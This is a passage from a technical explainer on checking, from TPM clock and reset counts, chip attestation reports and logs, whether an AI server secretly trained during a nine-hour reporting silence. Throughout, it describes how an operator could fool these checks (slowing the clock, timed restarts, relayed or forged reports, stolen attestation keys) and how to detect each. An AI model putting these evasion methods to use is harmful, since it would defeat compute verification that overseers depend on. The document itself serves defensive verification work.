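Software with the owner's or the platform's authorisation can also change Clock's rate to correct for a poor oscillator. In the standard's example, the oscillator should tick 10 million times a second, so the TPM adds one second to Clock after every 10 million ticks. Software can set that count anywhere between 8.5 million and 11.5 million. If the oscillator actually ticks 8.5 million times a second and the operator sets the count to 11.5 million, each second on Clock takes 1.35 real seconds, so Clock runs 26% slow. The standard gives a worst case of 32.5%, which makes r 0.675.

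| Longest interval between saves | Accurate clock | 15% slow | 32.5% slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 4 h 20 min | 5 h 6 min | 6 h 25 min |
| 4 seconds | 2 h | 2 h 21 min | 2 h 58 min |

Even the largest of these limits leaves more than two and a half hours without power. If the reset count and the attestation key are sound, the verifier can rule out that the server ran all night on approved firmware while the operator withheld its reports, which it could not do from measurements.

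A clock that runs slightly slow is not suspicious in itself. Nobody can move Clock back, so the standard suggests that software may deliberately keep it slow and move it forward when it needs an accurate reading. Hourly quotes from before the silence will show the server's normal rate, but not whether somebody slowed the clock after 22:00 and restored the rate before morning.

Some TPMs can audit chosen commands, which lets a verifier check whether anyone adjusted Clock's rate overnight. When the verifier collects the signed audit record at 22:00, the TPM closes the current audit log. The next audited command opens a new log and raises a counter that survives a power cut. If the audit covered the command that changes Clock's rate, and the counter had not moved by 07:00, nobody used the command overnight. Clock should then have kept roughly its earlier rate, unless a restart erased an earlier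 adjustment. The TPM also audits changes to the list of audited commands, so nobody could remove the command unnoticed. The PC profile makes the audit commands optional, so a verifier would have to insist on TPMs that include them.

### Why moving Clock forward cannot hide work

An operator who wants to hide work needs Clock to show less powered time than there was, but moving Clock forward makes it show more. If the server ran for four hours and the operator then added an hour, Clock would advance by five hours in total, and the verifier's limit would also go up by an hour.

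Setting Clock forward can still make the evidence useless. The standard expects well-managed computers to make one large correction after each start, to recover the time they spent switched off. On such a server, Clock would have advanced about nine hours between 22:00 and 07:00 whether the server had run all night or had been off and then corrected Clock at startup. A verifier who intends to use the limit should ask operators not to correct Clock.

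Because Clock can be set forward, it also gives no minimum for the time under power. The server may have run for half an hour before somebody added the other 90 minutes. Some main boards may also keep the TPM's timing circuit powered while the host is off, so that Clock keeps counting. Both possibilities make Clock overstate how long the server ran, so its reading is still a valid maximum.

A clock that paused on a running server would weaken this evidence. The PC profile lets an idle TPM switch off some internal parts to save power. The library standard requires the timing circuit to have power whenever the TPM does, but it allows Time to pause if the TPM reliably indicates that this happened. The verifier can test for the problem before any silence occurs by checking hourly quotes from a server that stays on. Clock should advance by about an hour between quotes, even when the server is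 idle.

### When the number of restarts is wrong

The formula depends on n, and the reset count gives only a minimum for n because it doesn't include starts that follow a hibernation-style shutdown. Under the standard's exception, each of those starts could also lose up to 70 minutes of Clock if Safe was "no" at the time.

An operator who knew this could exceed the four-hour-20-minute limit. With an accurate clock, fitting nine powered hours into a two-hour advance would take seven lossy restarts instead of two. The operator would have to stop the work and restart the whole server at least every 70 minutes. A training job that regularly saves its progress could tolerate this, but it takes planning, and few operators with an ordinary fault to explain would have done it. If the TPM saved its clock every few seconds, each restart could hide only a few seconds.

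The standard describes a similar trick, in which somebody makes Clock appear to stand still by repeatedly switching a computer on and cutting the power before the next save. Each start raises the reset count, so the standard suggests rules that combine Time with the count, such as allowing access to a secret for 20 minutes or two reboots.

Clearing the TPM would also defeat the calculation, unless the verifier requires an attestation key from the storage hierarchy.

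The limit applies directly only to the host, but the AI chips need a running host to give them work, so it also applies to them if they stayed in the server. Eight chips could have worked for at most about 35 chip-hours if the clock was accurate, or 51 in the slowest case, out of the 72 chip-hours in the silence.

### Oscillator drift

Computer clocks count the ticks of an oscillator, often a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant rate. Manufacturing differences make every oscillator run slightly fast or slow. Engineers call this error clock skew and measure it in parts per million (ppm). A clock with a skew of one ppm gains or loses a millionth of a second every second, or about 32 milliseconds over nine hours.

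Clock skew differs enough between machines to help identify them. Kohno, Broido and Claffy measured it over a network, without the owner's cooperation, in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (2005). Many operating systems put a timestamp in each packet they send. The researchers recorded when each packet arrived and plotted how far the sender's clock was ahead or behind over time. The slope is the skew. Network delays can only make a packet late, so the researchers fitted the line along the upper edge of the points, where the delays were shortest.

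The researchers measured 69 apparently identical PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. Clock skews ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm, so the fastest clock would have gained about four seconds a day. Some of the PCs were easy to distinguish by their skew, but others were too similar. Each PC's skew stayed fairly constant, with its highest and lowest 24-hour estimates differing by 0.71 ppm on average. Skew also changed little with location. Estimates for one laptop, taken in homes, offices and a library on both coasts of North America, differed by at most 0.67 ppm.

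Kohno and colleagues expected the method to be most useful for showing that a particular device was not involved in an event. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* (2014) later concluded that the spread of skews in real networks makes precise identification hard or even impossible. A verifier rarely needs clock skew to identify a server anyway, because the TPM's keys identify it much better.

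Clock skew might help expose simulated machines. Kohno and colleagues ran software that imitated 200 separate computers on one PC, and all 200 had nearly the same skew, whereas the skews of real machines would have differed. If the clocks of several supposedly separate TPMs drifted at nearly the same rate, the verifier would have reason to check whether one machine was simulating them all.

#### Heat and load

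Temperature changes an oscillator's rate, and a computer gets warmer when it works. Murdoch, in *Hot or Not* (2006), used this to find which of several computers was hosting a website on Tor, a network that hides where its sites are. One computer alternated between two hours of repeatedly downloading a 10-megabyte file from the site and two hours of no downloads. Another collected a timestamp directly from a suspected host every one to two seconds. If the suspected host's clock skew rose and fell in step with the downloads, it was probably hosting the site.

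The downloads warmed the host by 1 to 1.5 °C and shifted its skew by about 0.3 ppm. Murdoch saw the pattern in both PCs he tested. One PC's clock sped up with heat, although he had expected it to slow down, so anyone using the method would have to calibrate it for each machine.

Murdoch also ran a program designed to heat the processor as much as possible, which raised the temperature by 5 °C. The skew estimates ranged from −1.8 to 1.4 ppm. To check that heat, not the processor's workload, was shifting the skew, Murdoch warmed a PC from outside for two hours at a time. A 3 °C change was still detectable from another computer.

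### Could drift distinguish an idle server from a busy one?

If this worked on AI servers, it would help most when a server went silent but kept power and never restarted, because the other signed records look almost the same whether the server spent those hours idle or training.

The table converts the measured skews into time gained or lost over nine hours.

| Change in skew | Size | Effect over nine hours |
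|---|---|---|
| Load on Murdoch's hidden server | About 0.3 ppm | 10 milliseconds |
| Average gap between one PC's highest and lowest daily estimates, in Kohno and colleagues' study | 0.71 ppm | 23 milliseconds |
| Murdoch's 5 °C test, lowest to highest estimate | 3.2 ppm | 104 milliseconds |

Moderate load shifts clock skew by less than half the ordinary variation between daily estimates for one machine. Some of that variation was probably measurement error, since Kohno and colleagues could collect only about 48 packets an hour from each PC. Still, the verifier would need to know the server's normal skew to within a few tenths of a ppm and measure the clock to within a few milliseconds before and after the silence.

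Such precision is possible even over long distances. Zander and Murdoch (2008), in *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, identify two main sources of error. Packets take varying amounts of time to arrive, and timestamps are rounded to the clock's last tick. A clock that ticks 1,000 times a second has a rounding error of up to a millisecond, while the one-second timestamps that web servers send can be wrong by almost a second. They reduce the rounding error by timing each request to arrive just after a tick, when it is smallest. This made estimates up to 100 times more accurate for low-frequency clocks and up to 10 times more accurate for high-frequency ones.

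In the same paper, Zander and Murdoch measured the clock skew of a PC 22 network hops away. They added no load to the PC, but its estimated skew still varied between −0.63 and 0.88 ppm. That range is about five times the shift that load caused in Murdoch's experiment. A longer measurement would average out some of the variation, but the verifier gets only one average for each period without contact.

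The method also needs an oscillator that counts without a break. In the nine-hour case, each restart could have erased up to 70 minutes of Clock, hundreds of thousands of times more than the 10 milliseconds that load might have added or removed. Drift therefore can't be used to infer the load that night. It could help only after a silence in which the reset and restart counts stayed the same and Clock advanced by about nine hours.

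Time would measure such a silence better than Clock. An operator could hide a 10-millisecond loss on Clock by moving it forward by the same amount, but no command sets Time. A command that changes the oscillator's rate would affect both values, so the audit of that command would matter here too.

The TPM's own oscillator may cause difficulty because its permitted tolerance is 15%, or 150,000 ppm, about 3,000 times the largest skew that Kohno and colleagues found in their lab. A manufacturer could meet that tolerance with a cheap oscillator that responds to temperature much more strongly than quartz. This might make a busy server easier to recognise, or the oscillator's random variation might hide the effect of the workload.

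All these experiments used ordinary PCs, and AI servers differ in ways that could make load easier or harder to detect. Eight chips at 700 watts each give off 5.6 kilowatts, far more heat than any of Murdoch's machines. But the server's fans speed up to remove it, and the TPM may sit in the cool air at the front. Murdoch also cites a case in which load on one rack-mounted computer warmed its neighbour by 3 °C, so an idle server beside a busy one might look busy.

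A verifier would therefore have to test the method on the same server model before using it. Murdoch's design would suit this test well. The verifier would run the AI chips for two hours, leave them idle for two hours, and repeat the cycle for several days, collecting signed Time readings throughout. The trial should include nights when only the neighbouring servers are busy. Even if the trial succeeded, clock drift would probably be useful mainly as a reason to ask further questions, because an operator could alter it by warming or cooling the room.

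### The battery-backed clock and the operating system's time

The main board also has a real-time clock, which keeps the date and time. A coin-sized battery powers it when the server is unplugged. Because the clock runs whether or not the server has power, its reading doesn't show how long the server had power.

The operating system reads the real-time clock when it starts, then keeps time itself and usually corrects it from time servers on the network. Most timestamps in a server's logs, including those for program starts and driver errors, come from the operating system's clock. They are weak evidence because an administrator can set both clocks to any value. When the Trusted Computing Group analysed how reliable the TPM's Clock is, it assumed that an adversary could tamper with the real-time clock.

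Suppose an operator disconnected the server from the network, set the date back a week, ran a job and then restored the date. The job's log entries would be dated a week earlier but would still come after the 22:00 entries in the file. An investigator who read the entries in order would see the date jump back, but a search for entries dated between 22:00 and 07:00 would miss them.

The TPM can supply a better reference. If software regularly writes signed Time or Clock readings into the log, nobody can later produce a reading with an earlier value, except within the short interval that the Safe flag marks as doubtful. The verifier can then check whether the dates in the log advance at the same pace as the signed readings.

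### Innocent clock faults

Real-time clocks drift. One that drifted as fast as the fastest PC clock in Kohno and colleagues' lab would gain about 1.6 seconds in nine hours, or two minutes in a month. A server that had been off the network for a month might therefore correct its time by a couple of minutes when it reconnected. A two-minute correction after a single night would need a different explanation, such as a failing clock or someone changing the time.

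A flat battery causes a larger error. The real-time clock loses the date when the server is unplugged or the supply fails, and the next start begins with a default date that may be years in the past. The first log entries will have that date until the operating system corrects the clock. These entries can support an operator's claim of a power cut, because the clock would normally have kept running through a restart.

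The TPM's values can also mislead. If the power had failed at 22:05 and returned at 06:50, Clock might have been lower at 07:00 than at 22:00, because the TPM could have lost more time in the failure than it counted while powered. A fall of up to 70 minutes for each restart is normal as long as the reset count has gone up, but a verifier unfamiliar with the save interval might take it for tampering.

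Safe can also be wrong. According to the standard, it should change to "yes" once after a start and stay there while the TPM has power. In *tpm2_quote and "safe"*, a thread on a mailing list for TPM software, Roberts and Oliver (2018) discussed servers on which Safe was usually "no", changed to "yes" in an occasional quote and then went back, although the servers had not restarted in between. Oliver had taken thousands of quotes from about six machines, some of them five minutes apart. Oliver suspected that a power-saving feature was switching the TPM off. Roberts, who worked at Intel, thought the TPM itself was at fault, and the exchange ended without an answer.

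If Oliver was right, Clock may have been losing time on servers that were running normally, and the limit on powered time would not hold for them. Before relying on a server's clock, a verifier should therefore collect quotes for several ordinary weeks to check that Clock keeps pace with real time and that Safe behaves as the standard requires.

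## How replayed and forged reports are detected

The reset count and the clock limit are reliable only if the quotes that contain them are. The verifier has assumed so far that the 07:00 quote is new, that it comes from this server's TPM and that only that TPM holds the signing key. An operator could violate these assumptions by sending an old report again (replay), passing on a true report from a different device (relay) or signing a false report with a stolen key (forgery). The signature is valid in all three cases.

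| | What the verifier receives | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A genuine report from the right device, made at an earlier time | The nonce differs from the one the verifier just sent |
| Relay | A new, genuine report with the right nonce, from another device | The device's identifier or key differs from the registered one |
| Forgery | The right nonce, the right identifier and false contents | Nothing in a well-made report, though the manufacturer may have revoked the key, or other records may contradict the report |

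### Which device answered

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Trusted Attestation Protocol (TAP) Information Model* (2019) requires that a verifier be able to attribute evidence to a particular device. It leaves protocol designers responsible for preventing "Asokan" attacks, in which a compromised machine forwards the verifier's challenge to an uncompromised one and returns the response as its own.

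In a server with eight AI chips, a relay attack could require only a chip borrowed from another server. Intel's (2026) documentation for its Trust Authority attestation service includes a sample result for a batch of Blackwell chips, which share one nonce but have separate identifiers. The result also contains a single true-or-false value for the whole batch, which Intel calls the primary field to check. A borrowed chip would presumably pass that check if it were genuine and ran approved firmware, so the verifier has to compare every identifier with its own register of chips.

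A matching identifier shows which chip answered but not where it is, so an operator could collect the TPM's quote from one building and the chips' reports from another. Intel prefers to check a chip together with an encrypted virtual machine on its host. The chip and the virtual machine exchange keys for an encrypted channel, which ties the chip more closely to that host, but this works only when confidential computing is switched on.

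### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes three ways to establish that a report is fresh.

With timestamps, the device signs the time along with its measurements. The verifier subtracts that time from its own clock's reading and accepts the report if the difference is below a threshold that allows for some error between the clocks. A device can also date individual values, so the verifier can tell that a value in a report signed at 07:00 was measured at 05:20. The method depends on a clock that the operator cannot set, but many protected environments have access only to a clock outside them.

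With nonces, only the verifier needs a clock. If it sends a nonce (an unpredictable number) at 07:00:00 and at 07:00:03 receives a signed answer that includes it, the device must have signed within those three seconds. The verifier must store each nonce until the answer arrives, and the exchange takes an extra message.

The guarantee fails if the operator can guess or choose the nonce, because the operator can then have a chip sign reports in advance. Intel documents a way to attest AI chips alone in which the client software generates the nonce. That may be fine for a cloud customer who runs the client, but under an agreement the operator would probably run it. The verifier would then have to insist on its own nonces.

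Epoch identifiers suit large numbers of devices because many devices can share one identifier. A distributor regularly sends a new identifier to devices and verifiers, and each device puts the latest one in its reports. Only the distributor needs a clock. Because messages take time to arrive, verifiers normally accept a few recent identifiers. If a new one comes every ten minutes and the verifier accepts the current one and the one before it, an accepted report may be almost 20 minutes old.

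Anyone who can tamper with the epoch identifiers can hold every participant in one epoch indefinitely. A protected channel prevents tampering and can reveal missing or reordered identifiers, but the IETF warns that it doesn't stop delays. If someone delayed the identifiers on their way to the verifier, the verifier might accept a report made before the device was compromised as current.

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an IETF working group, defines several formats for these identifiers. One is a counter that must rise each time. The verifier should track the highest value it has accepted, since otherwise an older value might pass. A counter that rises by one is easy to guess, so an operator might have a chip sign the next value early. The draft mentions varying the increments, which would make guessing harder.

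### What a nonce leaves out

A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the device may have produced the signed values much earlier. The IETF gives the example of a device that measures itself at start-up, stores the results and signs them once it has a network connection and a nonce. An AI chip that started at 05:20 and answered a challenge at 07:00 would sign measurements from 05:20. A TPM quote includes current clock and counter values, but most of the PCRs it covers hold hashes from start-up.

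A device could narrow the gap by signing the age of each measurement. The verifier would then apply this test:

time since the verifier sent the nonce + age of the measurement when signed < threshold

Suppose the verifier checks the answer three seconds after sending the nonce, and the chip reports that it measured its firmware 100 minutes before signing. The measurement is then at most 100 minutes and three seconds old, if the chip reports ages correctly. NVIDIA's published claims include no such age. Even if they did, the age could cover only the time since the chip's last start. In the nine-hour case, a correct nonce at 07:00 would not show which firmware the chips ran at midnight.

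### Finding copies in a batch

A verifier may have to collect reports in batches from a site with a poor connection. Suppose it sends one nonce at 22:00, the server's TPM signs a quote with that nonce every hour, and the operator delivers the batch in the morning. Each of the six quotes below has a valid signature, the right nonce and a restart count of zero.

| Time claimed by the operator | Reset count | Clock |
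|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 17 | 800 h 0 min |
| 23:00 | 17 | 801 h 0 min |
| 00:00 | 17 | 802 h 0 min |
| 01:00 | 17 | 800 h 0 min |
| 02:00 | 17 | 801 h 0 min |
| 03:00 | 19 | 802 h 40 min |

The quotes for 01:00 and 02:00 are copies of those for 22:00 and 23:00. Clock can go back only if a restart loses some of the recorded time, and a restart would have raised one of the counts. Clock counts milliseconds, so two separate quotes would almost never have the same value. Without the copies, the batch has a three-hour gap in which the host restarted at least twice and Clock advanced 40 minutes.

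A more careful operator could avoid copying. Shortly after 22:00, software could take a quote, move Clock forward an hour and repeat until it had eight quotes for the rest of the night. The values would look right within the batch. But if the server then ran for six hours, a live quote at 07:00 would show that Clock had advanced about 14 hours in a nine-hour night, less any time lost in unclean restarts. Signed readings of Time would reveal this immediately, because no command sets Time and the readings would be only seconds apart.

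A verifier can't make these comparisons with reports from AI chips, because the published claims contain no clock or counter. It can still look for exact duplicates. H100s report their measurements through the standard Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), in which the device adds its own random number to each signed answer, so two genuine reports should never be identical. But a report that the chip signed in advance would not be a duplicate, so the verifier depends more on unpredictable nonces for AI chips than for the TPM.

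### Sites that nobody can query

A nonce requires a live exchange with the verifier, which is impossible during a network failure or at an isolated site. *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (TUDA; Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the nonce with signed times from an independent timestamp authority. The server can then produce dated evidence without waiting for a request.

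First, the server has to link its TPM's tick count, which measures time since the TPM started, to calendar time:

1. The TPM signs its current tick count.
2. The server sends a hash of that signed count to the timestamp authority, which returns a signed time that includes the hash.
3. The TPM signs its tick count again, together with a hash of the authority's answer.

The authority must have signed between the two tick counts, so if they are four seconds apart, the verifier can match them to calendar time to within four seconds. The error then grows as the TPM's clock drifts. If the clock runs 15% slow, which the TPM standard allows, the error would reach about ten minutes after an hour, though the server can reduce it by repeating the exchange.

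Next, the TPM creates a key that works only while the PCRs keep their present values, and certifies that restriction with its attestation key. When the restricted key signs a tick count, the signature is evidence that the PCRs still had those values. Fuchs and colleagues call for new evidence after each start, each relevant PCR change and at regular intervals. They suggest about once a minute for an audit log, which would give 540 records over a nine-hour network failure.

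These records could help an honest operator show that approved software stayed in place while the network was down. They wouldn't show what the AI chips were computing, and a dishonest operator could withhold them. The tick count also restarts when the TPM loses power. If a server started and stopped without reaching the timestamp authority, its records from that period would be in chronological order but have no calendar dates.

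The Trusted Computing Group describes a variant for current TPMs that places one Clock reading between two outside timestamps and uses it with the reset count. If the timestamps are ten seconds apart, the TPM took the reading within five seconds of their midpoint.

TUDA never became a standard. The draft by Fuchs and colleagues expired in January 2023, and its section on security considerations was still unwritten.

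### What NVIDIA's verifier checks

For each AI chip, NVIDIA's software checks the report's nonce and signature, and the certificates behind the signing key. The nonce check confirms that the report contains the number somebody gave the chip. The verifier must separately confirm that this number was its own, using the nonce included in the results.

The software also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. An operator who controls the network could try to replay an old favourable response, so the software sends a nonce with this request too. The results show whether the response included the nonce, whether its signature was valid and, if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, the reason. A certificate on hold, which normally means a temporary suspension, also produces a warning.

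In Intel's sample result, the chip's certificate expires at the end of the year 9999, so in practice only revocation would end its validity. The certificates for the driver and VBIOS reference files expire in late 2027, so a verifier that rechecked the report in 2028 might return a failure unrelated to the chip.

Checks can also fail because of the verifier's own services. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's online service is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Several such failures in a row could look as if the chips had stopped responding, even though they had answered every request.

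### Stolen keys and a state's access to its own machines

None of these checks would catch a careful forger who had the right key. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had extracted attestation keys from fully updated server processors and used them to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing protections. The manufacturers did not promise a fix. Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections, and AMD (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations.

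Cloud customers may accept that position if they trust the provider to guard its buildings, but a state that wants to hide a violation owns the building, and its engineers can work on the machines for as long as they like.

Signed evidence keeps some weight even then, because a forger would not normally invent evidence against itself. In the nine-hour case, an operator forging the 07:00 quote would presumably have written a reset count of 42, to match the story of one power cut. The reported count of 43 therefore suggests that the TPM made the quote. An operator who already had the keys could also have avoided the silence by sending forged reports every hour. The verifier should be more cautious about later reports that support the operator, because somebody might have extracted a key during the silence.

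The verifier can make forgery harder by checking each chip's identifier against a register. An operator hiding 2,000 chips would then need 2,000 keys. If the verifier accepted reports from any genuine chip, the operator could use one stolen key to sign reports for all of them.

Baker and colleagues would not rely on the chips alone against a determined state. Their other layers of verification include devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, none of which depends on a key inside the AI chip. They expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress, and that the layers based on people would need relatively little preparation.

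### What revocation does to old reports

When a manufacturer learns that somebody has stolen a key, it can revoke that key's certificate, and verifiers will then reject new reports signed with the key. A flaw that affects a whole product line calls for a broader response. On March 31, 2026, a researcher announced that he had extracted a key from an older family of consumer processors, and in April Intel (2026) said it would update its attestation service for the affected platform. A similar step for AI chips could make reports from thousands of honestly run machines fail verification on the same day.

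After a revocation, the verifier still has to work out which earlier reports it can trust. NVIDIA's claims include the reason for a revocation but no date, and the key may have been stolen months before anyone noticed. Fuchs and colleagues use the term "forward authenticity" for records that stay trustworthy even if the key is stolen later. This requires logging the evidence promptly, well before an attacker could be expected to obtain the key.

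Suppose an operator extracted a chip's key in March and the manufacturer revoked it in June.

| Report | Weight after the revocation |
|---|---|
| The verifier received it in January | As strong as before |
| The verifier received it in April | Doubtful, because the operator already had the key |
| It has a January date, but the operator first produced it in July | Very little, because the operator could have written it in July |

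In practice the verifier may not know when the key was compromised. It would then have to doubt every report received since it last had good reason to think the key was safe, such as after an inspection of the server.

Each time a verifier accepts a report, it should store the report, the nonce and the result of that day's revocation check. It could also have an independent authority timestamp a hash of the report, which would help if the operator later tried to disown a damaging report by claiming that someone had forged it with a stolen key.

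The date of receipt also matters for a saved quote from the start with count 42. The quote would be good evidence of which software had started if the operator handed it over at 07:00, but it could be a recent forgery if the operator first produced it a year later, after somebody had stolen the TPM's key.

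## Reading the records together after a nine-hour silence

At 07:00 in the nine-hour case, the host has not restarted since the boot with reset count 43. Some of the evidence will be lost at the next restart, so the investigator should collect it before arguing with the operator about what happened.

### The order of work

1. Tell the operator to leave the server running and not to reload the driver, update firmware, clear logs or remove parts. Check that the AI chips are in persistence mode. Otherwise the driver may unload when the last program using a chip closes, and the chip's energy total would start again from zero.
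2. Request a quote and a signed time report from the TPM, and an attestation report from each of the eight chips, all with new nonces.
3. Copy the records that a restart would erase: the event log, IMA's list of programs, and the chips' energy totals, recent errors and pending repairs.
4. Copy the records that would survive a restart, including the system log, the management controller's log and the chips' lifetime totals.
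5. Collect records from other machines, such as the job scheduler and any monitoring archive.
6. Compare everything with the verifier's own copy of the 22:00 reports.

The TPM can sign data supplied from outside along with its clock and counters, according to the Trusted Computing Group's standard. The investigator can therefore hash all the copied files and request a second quote that includes the hash. Neither side could then swap a file without the other noticing, although the signature would not prove that the files' contents are true.

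If the operator followed the first instruction, the second quote should show both counts unchanged and Clock advanced by the time that passed on the verifier's own clock. A reset count of 44 would mean somebody had restarted the host in the meantime. The quote would not reveal a chip reset or a driver reload, so the investigator should also read the chips' energy totals twice.

The job scheduler, which assigns work to servers, usually runs on a different machine, so the silent server's restarts don't affect the scheduler's records. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of faults on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 NVIDIA chips. Delta's scheduler database recorded each job's start and end times, servers and exit code. In the nine-hour case, a record that a job on the silent server died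 at 22:04 would support a power cut at about that time.

A monitoring archive may be more detailed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings that software can take once a second from any NVIDIA chip of the past several generations, including power draw, temperature and traffic to the host. Eight chips would produce about 2.3 million readings in nine hours. The readings are unsigned, so an operator could substitute a copy from a quiet night, but they should still agree with the other records. For example, if the server had been off for hours, the first reading after it started should show its chips close to room temperature.

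### Five rules that the records should obey

Whatever happened overnight, two sets of genuine records from the same undisturbed hardware should be consistent with each other in five ways.

| Rule | Innocent reasons for a breach | Reasons for concern |
|---|---|---|
| The reset count and the chips' lifetime totals never fall | A repair replaced the main board or a chip, or a new attestation key disguises the count differently | Someone cleared the TPM to hide restarts, or altered the driver to report lower totals |
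| Clock's advance fits the elapsed time | Software corrected Clock after start-up, or a power-saving feature paused it | Someone slowed Clock to hide work, or moved it forward to make the limit on powered time useless |
| Every reset has a boot log | Linux kept no logs from earlier starts | Someone deleted the log of a start that used unapproved software |
| Stored minimum versions never fall | A replacement part has a lower minimum, or a firmware update changed what the field means | Someone defeated the version check or forged the report |
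| The same chips report from the same host | A repair replaced a chip or the whole tray | Someone moved the chips, or borrowed others to answer for them |

The expected advance in Clock depends on the reset and restart counts. If neither has changed, the server kept power, and Clock should have advanced by about nine hours. A TPM within the standard's 15% tolerance would show between 7 hours 39 minutes and 10 hours 21 minutes. If someone had also adjusted the clock's rate, the range could widen to between about 6 hours 5 minutes and 11 hours 55 minutes. An advance of ten minutes with unchanged counts would point to a faulty TPM or a false quote. If either count has changed, a small advance is normal.

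Several breaches at once may have a single cause. A new main board changes the TPM's endorsement key, reset count and clock, but the eight chip identifiers stay the same. Clearing the TPM changes the reset count and clock but does not change the endorsement key. If both the TPM and all eight chips are different, the verifier is probably looking at another server.

Operators routinely replace chips. Delta's staff, for example, replace those whose memory repairs repeatedly fail, as Cui and colleagues describe. After a replacement, the operator should be able to produce the old chip or a record of its return to the supplier. If it can produce neither, the verifier has lost track of a chip that might still work.

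In the nine-hour case, the records break only the rule about boot logs, because the start with count 42 has no log. A missing log is expected on an ordinary Linux server. The records are consistent with each other but conflict with the operator's account of a single power cut.

### What each history would leave

The table starts from the 22:00 quote, which has a reset count of 41. "Powered time" means the time the host had power, minus up to 70 minutes for each unclean restart. A boot log matches if it lists the same software and settings as the 22:00 log.

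| History of the night | Reset count | Clock's advance | Boot log at 07:00 | Chip error log | Firmware versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network or reporting fault, chips idle | 41 | About nine hours | The same log as at 22:00 | No break | Same |
| Unreported work on approved firmware, no restart | 41 | About nine hours | The same log as at 22:00 | No break, perhaps some program errors | Same |
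| One power cut | 42 | Powered time | New, matching | A gap, then one driver start | Same |
| Power cut and a second restart | 43 | Powered time | New, matching | A gap, then one or two driver starts | Same |
| Chip fault, then a host reboot | 42 | About nine hours | New, matching | A serious fault, then a driver start | Same |
| Another operating system, then the approved one | 43, or 42 after a hibernation-style shutdown | Powered time | New, matching | A gap while the other system ran | Same |
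| Older chip firmware, then the approved release again | Probably 43, or 41 if only the driver changed | Powered time | New and matching, or unchanged if only the driver changed | Extra driver starts, some perhaps failed | Same |
| Firmware update left in place | 42 or more | Powered time | New, with some changed hashes if the host's firmware changed | A driver start | Newer |
| Chips moved to another server and back | 42 or more | Powered time of the original host | New, matching | A gap while the chips were away | Same |

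The firmware versions distinguish only the update that stayed in place. The operator could restore everything else before morning.

The chip error log can help explain why somebody restarted the host. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, sorts NVIDIA's Xid error codes by the remedy each one needs. Code 79, which means the host has lost contact with a chip, needs a host reboot. Codes 119, 145 and 149 need only a chip reset, and codes 31, 43 and 94 need only a program restart. If the operator blames a chip fault for the second restart, code 79 in the log would support that explanation, but code 31 would not.

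Code 119, a timeout in the chip's system processor, is harder to interpret because sites handle it differently. The 504-chip cluster resets the chip, which leaves the TPM's reset count unchanged, while on Delta the error led to a host reboot. The verifier should ask how this operator normally handles it and check the answer against earlier incidents.

A long repair is not suspicious in itself. After one system-processor fault on Delta, 23 hours passed between staff closing the server to new jobs and the end of the reboot. But such cases are rare. Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time, so each averaged about seven minutes of downtime a day. At that rate, a nine-hour outage equals about 75 days of downtime.

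### Which histories fit the nine-hour case

Suppose the same storage-hierarchy key signed both quotes and the morning boot log matches the earlier one. The reset count and the clock each rule out a night without restarts, whether the chips were idle or working. After a chip fault and one reboot, the reset count would have been 42 and the clock would have advanced by about nine hours. The unchanged versions rule out an update that stayed in place.

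The operator's account of a single power cut remains possible only if the server also restarted itself during start-up, so it is one of the histories with a second restart.

Four explanations remain. The power may have failed and something restarted the host a second time. The operator may have started another operating system, or installed older chip firmware, and then restored the original software and firmware. Or the chips may have spent part of the night in another server. The signed records would be the same in all four cases, so they can't show which one happened.

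The investigator should ask the operator questions whose answers other records can confirm.

| Question for the operator | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|
| When did the host start each time? | The TPM's signed Time reading, the management controller's log and the chips' driver starts |
| Who or what caused the second restart? | Repair tickets, Xid codes and the reset count after earlier planned reboots |
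| Which software ran during the start with count 42? | A saved log and a stored quote, handed over now |
| Which other machines lost power? | Their reset counts and the building's power records |
| Where were the eight chips all night? | Their driver-loaded totals, camera footage and door records |

The investigator should ask the operator for the start times before revealing the Time reading. If the reading implies that the last start was at 05:20 and the operator independently gives the same time, that answer is stronger evidence than one the operator could have fitted to the reading. The investigator should also interview the technicians on duty separately, before telling them the reading.

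A real power cut should be easy to document, because site staff would probably remember such a rare event and have some record of it. Only one of the eight system-wide outages on Delta over 855 days came from a power problem, which a tornado caused. Three came from the network, two from the file system and two from maintenance.

If the answers agree with the records, the verifier can reasonably conclude that the server restarted a second time after a power cut. If they don't, the verifier can count the unexplained time against the operator without deciding what happened. If the chips stayed in this server, the unexplained time is at most 51 chip-hours, a tiny share of a large training run.

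### If one reading were different

#### No resets and a nine-hour advance

Suppose the 07:00 quote had shown a reset count of 41, an unchanged restart count and a Clock that had advanced nine hours. The server would have kept power all night, and the operator's story would be wrong as it stands. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as a power cut that took down a network switch while the server ran on backup power.

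No signed record would then limit how much work the chips could have done, so all 72 chip-hours would be possible. The quote would rule out a restart into another operating system, but not a kernel replaced with kexec. It would also make a chip move unlikely, because staff normally shut a server down before removing its AI chips.

The unsigned evidence would be much better than in the original case, because no restart had erased it. IMA's list would cover the whole night, and the chips' energy totals would have run without a break unless somebody reloaded the driver. A night of heavy work would be obvious from those totals. To hide it, an operator would have to alter or reload the driver, and a reload would leave a trace.

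#### Two resets and a ten-minute advance

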